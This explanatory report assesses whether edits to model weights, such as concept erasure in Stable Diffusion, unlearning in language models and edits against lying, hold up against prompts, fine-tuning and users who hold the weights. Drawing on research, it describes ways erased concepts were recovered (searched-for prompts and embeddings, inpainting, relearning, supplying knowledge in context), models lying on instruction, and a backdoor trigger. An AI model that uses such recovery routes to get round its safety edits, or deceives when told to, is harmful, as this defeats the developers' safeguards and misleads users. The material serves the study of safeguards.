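# Are edits to a model's parameters a durable control? Side effects, reversibility and users who hold the weights

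## What is an edit to a model's parameters, and what would make it durable?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends less on written rules than on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the network by feeding it text or images and adjusting the weights slightly each time its output is wrong. A parameter edit is a targeted change to the weights of a trained model, intended to alter one fact, concept or behaviour without changing the rest of the model.

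Developers may want to edit a model because facts go out of date, artists object to imitation, or the model may provide more information about pathogens than they want to release. Training a new model would solve any of these problems, but it costs too much to do routinely. Filters and instructions are cheap, but people with their own copy of the model can remove them. Editing is meant to be nearly as permanent as retraining at a small fraction of the cost. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that users could not circumvent their edits even if they had the weights.

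### Weights, activations and layers

GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 1.5 billion weights, while the largest models now have a trillion or more. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", it predicts "Seattle".

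Activations are the lists of numbers that pass through a model's layers. In a single step, a layer multiplies its incoming activations x by a matrix of weights W to produce outgoing activations y, written y = Wx. Activations depend on the prompt and are gone when the run ends, so changing x affects only that run. The weights remain, so replacing W with W + Δ affects every later run on that copy of the model, whoever uses it.

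Stable Diffusion 1.4, which draws pictures from a text prompt, consists of three networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by the encoded prompt. A decoder then expands the compressed result into a full picture. Most of the edits discussed for image generators change the denoising network, because it combines the prompt with the emerging picture.

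Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It can change all the weights or only some of them. A variant called LoRA takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The developer can keep these in a separate file or merge them permanently into the original weights.

### What an edit can change

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for rewriting single facts in GPT-2 XL by changing one matrix in one middle layer. After one such edit, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. A good edit must hold when the question is rephrased, without changing the model's answers about other things.

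Erasing a concept or a body of knowledge is a different task, because the editor wants to remove something and may not care what replaces it. Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion using only his name. In language models, this is usually called unlearning, and the target may be a set of books, one person's data or a branch of hazardous biology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between concept erasure, which suppresses or removes what a model associates with a concept, and knowledge editing, which replaces one association with another.

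An edit can also target a behaviour, such as how readily a model refuses dangerous requests or agrees with whatever the user says. *EnchTable* (2025), a paper on carrying safety training over into fine-tuned models, defines model editing broadly enough to include this: any change to behaviour within a chosen domain that needs little data and leaves behaviour outside that domain unchanged. The categories overlap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses proposals to give models false beliefs about hazardous procedures, which would use fact rewriting to achieve erasure.

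Editing and fine-tuning both change a model's weights, and the difference between them is one of degree. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) lists direct fine-tuning as an editing method, and Gandikota and colleagues' erasure method consists of 1,000 small fine-tuning steps on part of the denoising network. Meng and colleagues compared their own editing method with fine-tuning. Training one layer on the new fact made GPT-2 XL give the new answer in 99.6% of 10,000 test cases, against 99.8% for their method. People usually use "edit" to mean a small, targeted change that someone has checked for damage elsewhere.

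The literature also uses "model editing" for some methods that leave the weights unchanged. *When control meets large language models* (2026) separates parameter-modifying methods from parameter-preserving ones, which store the correction in an external memory or an added module. Anyone who holds the model can remove an added module, so when assessing durability, parameter-preserving methods belong with the external controls.

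### Where the other controls sit

| Control | Where it sits | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | In separate software around the model | Whoever runs that software |
| System prompt | In text placed ahead of the user's own | Whoever runs the model; sometimes a user with a clever prompt |
| Activation steering | In code that alters activations during a run | Whoever runs the model |
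| Filtering of training data | Upstream, before the weights exist | Nobody, but someone able to train the model can supply what it missed |
| Parameter edit | In the weights | Nobody, but someone able to change the weights can change them again |

Filters range from simple pattern matching to a second language model that reads every input and output. The first release of Stable Diffusion included a filter for sexual images, but users could easily disable it because the code and weights were public. Gandikota and colleagues had this in mind when they argued for putting the safeguard into the weights.

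A system prompt is a standing instruction from the developer. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often steers a model better than more invasive methods do, but the instruction can become less effective in long conversations, and it doesn't change the underlying model. In activation steering, the operator adds a fixed direction to the activations at some layer, for instance a direction that reduces flattery, and adds it again in every run. Steering tends to work less well on tasks that differ from those used to find the direction.

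Filtering the training data is the only one of these controls that keeps unwanted material from entering the weights at all, but it takes a lot of computation. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained on images filtered for explicit content, took 150,000 hours of processor time. The filtering reduced explicit output but far from eliminated it. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 417 pictures with exposed body parts from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Casper and colleagues also point out that a language model that never learned a subject can answer questions about it if the user pastes a textbook into the prompt.

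### Levels of access

How much any control protects depends on what the user can access. Most people can only send prompts to a model running on the provider's machines. They can look for wording that gets past a safeguard, but the provider controls the filters, the system prompt and the weights, and can correct its own mistakes. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering.

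A fine-tuning service is an intermediate case. The customer supplies training examples, and the provider trains the model on its own computers and lets the customer use the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service where the customer can also write the training procedure, while the company runs the machines and stores the results. Most of the models it offers have weights that anyone can download. With a closed model, the provider can inspect the examples before training on them, but people can disguise harmful data, and several of the published demonstrations of tampering that Casper and colleagues cite used services of this kind. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which, according to its *Deprecations* page, stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from all customers on 6 January 2027.

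Someone with full weight access has the model's files. They can run the model without filters, read its activations, train it further or edit it, and no one else has to know. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall them. Casper and colleagues contrast the reversal of the GPT-4o update with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights that users were downloading more than three million times a month.

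### Suppression and removal

Suppose a model that has undergone unlearning gives the wrong year for the founding of the World Health Organization. We can't tell from that answer alone whether the correct year, 1948, has been suppressed or removed. Suppression means the year is still in the weights, but another part of the model keeps it out of the output. If it has been removed, the weights no longer hold it and the model would have to learn it again.

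Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use this example to make the difference exact. They imagine a second world in which the true year was 1949 and a model went through the same training and unlearning. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody could tell from the resulting weights which world a model came from. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the true answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

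Nobody can readily compute that for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. The 628 could not have taught it the 157, so any answers that came back must still have been in the weights. For facts from the model's original training, at least 88% of the earlier accuracy returned with every unlearning method they tried, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. This figure probably overstates the recovery a little, because the questions were multiple choice and lucky guesses count towards both the original and the recovered accuracy, but most of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

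A model can retain knowledge that no longer shows in its outputs after unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes this to some neurons learning, during unlearning, to block the old knowledge from showing without removing it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) suggests that the last stage of the network, which turns activations into words, can become insensitive to a subject that the earlier activations still carry.

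Image generators pose the same puzzle. After an edit to erase dogs, a model asked for a dog typically returns a coherent picture of something else. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), two of whom also made the 2023 claim, observe in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a model also returns a coherent picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. We would therefore expect a picture without a dog whether the edit removed the model's knowledge of dogs or only steers its output away from them.

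Suppression can be a deliberate choice. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, treats it as the more pragmatic aim, since thorough removal often means changing all the weights and may harm the model. Researchers also disagree about what counts as removal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased once no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning would. By that standard, RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful prompts, erases knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested RMU and found that it mostly hides knowledge. Which description fits depends on the user's access. A user who can only prompt the model may never notice the difference, but a user with the weights can fine-tune it, so the stricter standard should apply there.

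### Three meanings of "durable"

A durable edit should hold for any input. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris when asked in English should also do so in French, halfway through a long story, and under a prompt designed to bring back Seattle. Anyone who can use the model can test this, and someone with the weights can have a computer search for inputs that bring back the original answer.

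An edit's persistence is how well it survives later training. A company may, for example, fine-tune an edited model on customer-service transcripts without considering the edit. This can undo the edit even though nobody intended to, and the company may not find out until the old behaviour reappears in use.

A durable edit would resist deliberate reversal, in which someone trains or edits the model to restore the old behaviour. The useful measure is tamper resistance, meaning how much data, computing power and skill the attempt takes. For unlearning, researchers often gauge this with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model briefly and see how fast the missing knowledge returns.

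An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, suppressed knowledge may stay out of reach of every prompt anyone tries but return after a short round of training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades methods along these lines, from behavioural suppression, which holds against ordinary prompting, up to "true forgetting", where the model behaves like one that never saw the data. According to the survey, true forgetting holds against every class of adversary, including those with the weights. That seems too generous, because a model that never saw the data can still learn it. A determined person with the weights could reverse the removal with roughly the effort of teaching the subject from scratch, which is very little for a single date but could be a great deal for a whole field of expertise.

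## Why were weight edits said to be impossible to circumvent?

Gandikota and colleagues published their erasure method in March 2023. Their claim that nobody could circumvent it is easiest to understand when compared with the controls that editing was supposed to replace.

### The safeguards already in use

Stability AI's August 2022 announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, describes a safety classifier that came with the software by default and had settings users could readily adjust. The classifier was a separate program, with its own folder on the model's official download page, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, beside those for the text encoder, denoising network and decoder. It checks a picture only after those three networks have made it, so they work equally well without it. Gandikota and colleagues cite an online tutorial from the same month with a title about removing the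 filter in five seconds.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) proposed another approach, which was to steer each picture away from inappropriate content during generation, using what the model had learned and no outside classifier. The steering is an extra calculation in each run, so people running their own copy can leave it out.

Retraining on filtered data changes the weights, but it is very expensive. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the base model from scratch for 1.4 million steps of 2,048 images each. Gandikota and colleagues give a figure of 150,000 processor hours for this run, which is doubtful because they cite the model card for version 1.4. The version 2 card lists 200,000 hours, but under a heading that still refers to version 1. Either figure is far more than someone who wants to remove one artist's style could afford.

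### How the erasure method works

The method reverses classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes Stable Diffusion follow its prompt. With guidance, the network predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice at each denoising step, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the predictions is the direction in which the prompt moves the picture. The software multiplies this difference, by 7.5 in several of the 2023 tests, so that the picture matches the prompt more closely.

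Gandikota and colleagues trained the network to move in the opposite direction whenever the prompt names the unwanted concept. Their training rule is:

ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

Here x_t is the unfinished picture at step t, c is the text that names the concept, and ε is a prediction of the noise. θ* is the original weights, which stay frozen, and θ is the weights being trained. The bracket is the original model's prediction with the prompt minus its prediction without it, which measures how the concept changes the prediction. The number η (eta) sets how strongly training shifts the prediction in the opposite direction. The arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right side.

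Suppose at one point in the picture the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 when the prompt is "Van Gogh", so the name adds 0.3. When given that name, the edited model learns to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 if η = 1, and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 if η = 3.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The copy under training starts drawing the concept and stops partway, which gives an unfinished picture.
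2. The frozen original predicts the noise in that picture, once with the concept's name and once without.
3. The training program combines the two predictions into a target, using the rule above.
4. It then adjusts the weights of the copy slightly, so that the copy's own prediction for the concept's name comes closer to the target.

One edit takes 1,000 of these rounds, each with a single picture that the model supplies itself.

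The rule comes from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted an edited model in which the probability of drawing a picture x is

P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c|x)^η

where P_θ*(c|x) is the probability, according to the original model, that the concept c describes the picture. Dividing by this makes pictures that fit the concept rarer relative to all others, and a larger η makes them rarer still. Bayes' rule gives P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x). Taking logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to x, removes P(c), which doesn't depend on the picture, and leaves

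∇log P_θ*(x) − η [∇log P_θ*(x|c) − ∇log P_θ*(x)]

A standard result, Tweedie's formula, connects each of these gradients to a noise prediction, and replacing them one by one produces the training rule.

The probability statement covers every picture the model might draw, whatever the prompt, but the training rule sets a target only for the model's prediction given the prompt c. Any effect on other prompts has to come from the network using the same weights for all prompts.

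### Which weights to change

How far an edit's effect spreads depends on which layers the editor trains. Cross-attention layers bring the words of the prompt into the picture, and self-attention layers relate parts of the picture to one another. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one generated from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only in that picture, while self-attention contributed in both.

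They therefore offered two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and they recommend it for erasing artists' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers of the denoising network. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some of it from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those pictures mostly unchanged.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" sought to remove nudity whatever the prompt said, because a prompt can produce it without mentioning it. The test used a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski had drawn from real users' requests, some of which look harmless. In the benchmark's sexual category, automatic classifiers flagged 35% of the unedited model's pictures as inappropriate. With η = 3, the figure was 23% for ESD-x and 12% for ESD-u.

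### What the edits achieved

Across all 4,703 prompts, ESD-u at η = 1 reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, well below the count for version 2.0. Raising η erased more but damaged the model's pictures of ordinary objects. Gandikota and colleagues checked for this damage by having an image classifier identify 1,000 pictures from each of ten classes.

| Strength (η) | Nudity erased | Fall in accuracy on ordinary objects |
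|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the setting from 3 to 10 removes only a little more nudity and more than doubles the damage. Even at the highest setting, about 8% of the original nudity remains, or roughly 60 pictures.

The edit did not clearly suppress more content than Safe Latent Diffusion, a form of guidance that users can switch off. In the sexual category, the classifiers flagged 16% of pictures from ESD-u at η = 1, against 14% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting and 6% at its strongest. Gandikota and colleagues describe the two methods as on par in their abstract, so the case for editing the weights depended heavily on permanence.

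Whole classes of object were harder to erase cleanly. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each edited to remove one class, and generated 500 pictures per class from each model. On average, the classifier recognised the erased class in 12.6% of its pictures, down from 78.2% before the edit. For the nine classes that the edit was meant to preserve, the average also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

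Results for individual classes varied widely around the averages. Erasing French horns cut their recognition from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also cut recognition of the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches was much less effective. Their recognition fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and the edit tended to remove the crosses but leave the buildings.

Erasure worked best on artists' styles. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. The unedited model's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for real works by a similar artist. Erasure with ESD-x lowered the score to 1.12, and Safe Latent Diffusion lowered it to 2.00. ESD-x also did less harm to styles that were meant to be unaffected. Imitations of other artists scored 2.92 with ESD-x and 2.50 with Safe Latent Diffusion. The panel was small, but the gap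 in the erasure scores is large.

### The claim and its wording

In the abstract, Gandikota and colleagues say that their edit "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The version published at a computer vision conference later that year keeps this wording. They are more careful elsewhere, writing in the introduction that users "cannot" circumvent erasure "easily" and, in the discussion of earlier work, that the method is "difficult to circumvent". On their project page, they summarize their argument by calling the method "not easy to circumvent because it modifies weights".

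If circumvention is impossible, a developer can publish an edited model without worrying about the erased concept, but if it is only difficult, the developer needs to know how difficult and for whom. Gandikota and colleagues drew the more confident conclusion, writing that erasure made a model's weights safe to distribute.

The paper and its appendices report no test of either version, whether by retraining an edited model or by searching for inputs that bring a concept back. In the closest experiment, described in an appendix, the researchers erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models in 38 on average. This was good evidence that an edit affects more than the exact words used to make it, but a prompt with different wording still produced the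 tower about half as often as before.

### The argument and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the argument for the claim runs as follows:

- Whoever runs a model can detach a control that sits outside its weights.
- A parameter edit sits in the weights.
- An edited model therefore has no separate control to detach.
- Users therefore cannot circumvent the edit, even if they have the weights.

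The argument is sound up to its conclusion. People did remove Stable Diffusion's external filter, and an edited model is a single set of numbers with no part labelled as the safeguard. In practice, though, an edit can restrict people with weight access only if the developer makes it before release. Version 1.4 had been public for months by March 2023, so anyone who wanted its unedited weights could download them.

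The conclusion doesn't follow, because detaching a control is only one way around it. It would follow only if people with the weights also could not change them again or find inputs that evade the edit.

There were already reasons to doubt that users would be unable to change the weights. Gandikota and colleagues had themselves altered what a published model would draw, using 1,000 short rounds of training and no outside pictures. Anyone who received the edited model would have the same kind of access and could use the same kind of tool. Four months earlier, users had complained about what was missing from Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that they could fine-tune the missing material back in, and that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it. That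 model had been trained on filtered data, so most of the missing material had never been in its weights. Restoring a concept that a model had once learned should, if anything, be easier.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both removing safety code and undoing earlier safety fine-tuning among the things malicious users can do with open weights. Moving a safeguard from the code to the weights protects only against the first. Users can even weaken a safeguard in the weights without meaning to. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog partly restored a model's ability to draw guns after ESD had erased it.

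It is also unsafe to assume that no input can get past the edit. The 134 pictures that remained after the nudity edit came from prompts written before the edited model existed. Someone deliberately looking for a way past the edit should do better. Lu and colleagues later showed this with inputs found by a computer search, which raised recognition of erased concepts from 3.6% to 65.9% for ESD-x and from 1.0% to 31.8% for ESD-u.

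Gandikota and colleagues could also have defended the conclusion by citing their claim that the method removes the concept from the model's parameters, since no prompt could bring back a concept that was truly gone. But the training rule only changes what the network predicts after seeing the concept's name, and it does not penalise knowledge left elsewhere. The 2023 experiments measured only the generated images, so they could not show whether the concept had been removed or suppressed.

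On a charitable reading, "circumvent" meant switching a safeguard off. When Gandikota and colleagues call earlier methods easy to circumvent, their example is the tutorial for disabling the filter. In this sense they were right about their edit. The milder wording on the project page is also reasonable, since retraining a model takes more effort and skill than removing a filter in five seconds. They didn't measure how much more, which is a question of tamper resistance.

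### Narrower versions of the claim

Later papers have made more modest versions of the argument. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited five language models, without training them, to make them less likely to lie when told to. They gave each model pairs of prompts, one asking for a true answer to a question and the other for a false answer to the same question. They then found the weights most involved in the false answers and rescaled 4% of the weights in each matrix they edited. On a benchmark of instructions to deceive, the models answered honestly 84.9% of the time after the edit, up from 63.0%. A system prompt demanding honesty achieved 77.4%.

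Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues claim that nobody can undo the edit by changing or deleting instructions in the prompt. This is true because the edit is in the weights, which prompts don't change. The claim applies only to people who control just the text, and some prompts can still succeed, as about 15% of the answers were still not honest. The researchers also present editing as an addition to prompting. In a second experiment, on instructions to write sexist answers, the edit reduced sexist responses from 57.9% to 24.3%, and adding a prompt that asked for fairness reduced them to 11.9%.

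*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes a smaller claim still. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular word in the prompt sets off. Once the researchers had identified the trigger word, they could edit the weights to stop the model responding to it or filter the word out of prompts before they reached the model. They tried both on six backdoors in a small language model, each of which had previously worked every time. On average, the backdoors still worked 10% of the time after the edit and 5% with the filter. The filter was one line of code and did not reduce accuracy on normal prompts, while the edit reduced it slightly.

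The researchers decided against presenting the edit as their paper's defensive contribution. They credit it with one narrow advantage, that it "travels with the weights". Anyone who passes on the model also passes on the fix, while a filter has to be installed everywhere the model runs. This helps a company that downloads a model and wants the fix but might forget to install the filter, as long as the company leaves the edit in place.

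## Do edits hold against prompts and other inputs?

A user who doesn't change the weights can still choose all the text the model receives, and sometimes images too. Whether these inputs can get around an edit depends on how far the edit generalizes beyond the inputs used to make it.

### An edit against orders to lie

The most favourable evidence comes from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, who edited a model to resist instructions to lie. In the simplest version, they built pairs of prompts from only 25 general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is, and compared the model's activations on the two prompts in each pair.

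In a layer that computes y = Wx, the weights in column j of W multiply the incoming activation x_j. The researchers measured the average size of x_j under orders to answer falsely (F_j) and truthfully (T_j), and calculated a contrast:

c_j = v F_j − (1 − v) T_j, where v = r / (1 + r)

They usually set r to 0.37 for the lying edit, which makes v about 0.27. The contrast is then positive only if the activation is more than 2.7 times as large under orders to answer falsely. Each weight's score is its own size multiplied by the contrast:

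s_ij = |W_ij| c_j

Suppose an activation averages 6 when the model is told to answer falsely and 1 when it is told to answer truthfully. The contrast is 0.27 × 6 − 0.73 × 1 = 0.89, so a weight of −0.5 in the activation's column scores about 0.45. If the activation only doubles, from 1 to 2, the contrast is negative and the weights in its column rank low.

The last step multiplies the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix by 1 + α. Setting α to −1 sets these weights to zero. Most of the final edits used a value slightly below −1, which shrinks each weight and flips its sign. Fewer than 1% of the weights had positive scores, so most of the 4% did not. Editing only the weights with positive scores made the model as honest as the full edit did, while editing only the rest of the 4% had almost no effect.

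The edit raised the average share of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9%, but the gain varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B went from 31.0% to 87.7%, and OLMo-2-7B from 51.1% to 72.5%. On a larger OLMo-2 model with 32 billion weights, an instruction to be honest in the system prompt worked better than the edit (82.8% against 69.8%).

The researchers' second edit was meant to make models resist instructions to write sexist answers. The share of sexist answers, as scored by an automatic grader, fell from 57.9% to 24.3%, but this may overstate the edit's effect. When four people read a sample of the answers, they found sexist content in 38% of those from the edited models and 53% of those from the unedited ones, a difference too small to confirm with that sample.

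### Other wordings, languages and conversations

An edit is of little use if it works only on the kind of prompt it was built from. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues wrote the order to lie in seven formats, which differed in features such as where the order appeared (the system prompt, the user's message or a retrieved document) and whether the answer was a single word or a paragraph. They built an edit from each format and tested it on the others. In formats with a single exchange, four edited models answered honestly 95.8% of the time on average, compared with 65.3% for the unedited models and 83.4% for activation steering.

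The edit had mixed results in longer conversations, where the model had already given a false answer and the user asked again. It raised the share of honest answers from 21.4% to 90.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 60.7% to 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The share fell from 68.0% to 66.2% on Phi-4-mini and from 58.4% to 51.3% on Falcon3-3B. A likely reason is that the edited weights take effect while the model reads the order, so they have less influence once a false answer is in the conversation.

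The researchers also translated the order into Spanish and Chinese, though they had built the edit from English prompts. Phi-4-mini still answered honestly 93–94% of the time. No model lost more than about seven percentage points compared with the English order. On two of the five models, however, a system prompt or activation steering did better than the edit. The researchers conclude that the edit is partly specific to English.

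The effect is also specific to orders to lie. When a prompt gave honesty a downside without telling the model to lie, the edit made no difference. But an edit built only from the prompts about sexism raised Llama's honesty under orders to lie from 37.9% to 74.7%. These edits therefore weaken, among other things, the model's readiness to follow a certain kind of instruction, whatever its subject.

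Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues explicitly assume that an adversary cannot modify or replace the weights. Their tests used instructions written or translated in advance, and none used an automated search for wording that would defeat a particular edit.

### Rewritten facts and unlearned knowledge

Edits to single facts depend more on how the prompt is worded. *SAKE* (2025) reports that ROME, the fact-editing method of Meng and colleagues, scores 99.55% on the edits themselves in GPT-2 XL, but only 73.70% on whether they generalise. Ordinary conversation can also undo an edit. According to *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), researchers usually test an edited fact with an isolated question, but earlier dialogue on related topics often makes the model return to its original answer. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might answer "Seattle" again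 after some talk about Seattle, even if nobody is trying to break the edit.

*SAKE* found that models given a new fact in the prompt, instead of in their weights, are easily swayed when the user expresses doubt about that fact.

The evidence is mixed on whether unlearning holds against prompts. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a version of the language model Yi-6B whose score on the unlearned material had fallen from 78.9 to zero. Extraction prompts, jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safety training) and attempts to restore the material through context all failed to bring it back, and only further training worked. But this was one model, unlearned with one method on a simple task. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering some supposedly unlearned knowledge by changing only the prompt. This recovered about twice as much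 as drawing repeated random answers from the model, which can also reveal knowledge missing from its most likely answer.

### Erased concepts and ordinary descriptions

The gap between tested prompts and real ones is easy to see in image generators. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods, including ESD, with 5,056 prompts that combine everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, such as "small red wooden car". Unedited Stable Diffusion drew the requested object about 92% of the time. After erasure, it still did so in 23–35% of cases, depending on the method, even though the prompts named the object outright.

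Erasing a broad category worked even less well. A model edited to erase vehicles would still draw a car when asked for one. Saha and colleagues found that using narrower terms like this bypassed the edit more than 80% of the time in six categories. Finding this failure takes no skill, since someone who wants a picture of a car would ask for one. A developer who erases a category would have to list its members and test each one.

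### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two explanations of how an erased concept disappears from a model's pictures. In avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt guides the model, so the concept's name produces something else, though the model can still draw the concept. In destruction, the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept however it is guided. A destroyed concept should therefore be hard to bring back with any input, whereas the right input should bring back an avoided one.

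The tests covered seven methods for erasing a concept from an image model, using ten objects and three art styles. ESD-x and ESD-u are the two versions of the original erasure method. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula, and RECE repeats the calculation to catch inputs that would revive the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make pictures of the concept less likely. STEREO looks for prompts that revive the concept and trains the model to resist them.

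The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The final column shows accuracy for concepts that the edits were meant to leave unchanged.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched-for text | Searched-for embedding | Unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
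| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful. The two searches test whether some other input still leads to the concept. One looks for text, and the other for an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. The highest recovery rates come from embeddings, which nobody can type as a prompt, so the lower rates in the text column are more relevant for someone limited to text. Running either search requires the weights, but once someone has found text that works, other people can copy it.

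Recovery through an embedding doesn't prove that the concept was still in the weights. Researchers developed the technique to teach a model a "word" for something new from example pictures, and Lu and colleagues supplied 100 pictures of each erased concept. Some of the recovered likeness may have come from those pictures. This leaves open whether the edit removed the concept or suppressed it, but in either case the edited model produced images that the edit was meant to prevent.

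Another probe tests whether the edited model can finish a picture of the erased object after the unedited model has run the first 10 of 50 denoising steps. This is not a realistic threat, because anyone who can run the unedited model could let it finish the picture, but it exposes a weakness that the searches miss. STEREO, which had held up well against searched-for inputs, produced the erased object 21.2% of the time. Its training had used searched-for prompts, so good results on similar inputs were expected, but they did not fully carry over to visual inputs.

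A related probe hides part of a picture and has the model fill the gap. The task-vector model painted recognisable pieces of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, even though it had resisted the embedding search. Erased concepts also returned without any special input. When Lu and colleagues used a standard sampling routine that adds fresh noise at every step, the classifier recognised the erased concept in about 20% of pictures from ESD-x and 13% from ESD-u.

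The ESD results may slightly understate how resistant the method's edits can be, because Lu and colleagues trained them for 200 steps, compared with 1,000 for the 2023 edits. Longer training would have to close a very large gap, though, and 200 steps were enough to block nearly all the ordinary prompts.

The images a model produces in place of an erased concept also fit the distinction between avoidance and destruction. As Lu and colleagues increased the strength of an edit, models edited with gradient ascent or the task-vector method tended to settle on one consistent substitute, while those edited with ESD produced a variety of unrelated images. They therefore class ESD and UCE as closer to avoidance and gradient ascent as closer to destruction. They don't treat the division as absolute, and STEREO's mixed results support that caution.

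No method in the comparison was both hard to get around and harmless to the rest of the model. STEREO blocked nearly every way of getting the model to draw a church or a golf ball, but it also made the model noticeably worse at drawing other things, scoring only 52.8% on unrelated concepts. UCE, which was easier to get around, scored 75.0% on unrelated concepts, close to the 78% that the unedited model achieved on its own pictures of the test objects.

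### Supplying the missing knowledge

Language models are open to a different approach, which works even if an edit has removed its target completely. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a user can put the missing knowledge back through the prompt. Capable models can learn from what they read during a conversation, without any change to their weights. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, q a question about the removed subject and p an explanation supplied by the user, then

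M̂(p + q) ≈ M(q)

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers but retains the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped". A user can describe a big, striped cat, give it any name and ask questions about it. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but then the model could no longer reason about zebras. Dangerous knowledge raises the same problem when it consists of harmless pieces that the model needs for other purposes.

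Shumailov and colleagues point out that this applies to perfect unlearning too. At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the material, and such a model can still read an explanation in its prompt. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they accept that filters have limits too. The paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't measure how well a real model would do with supplied material.

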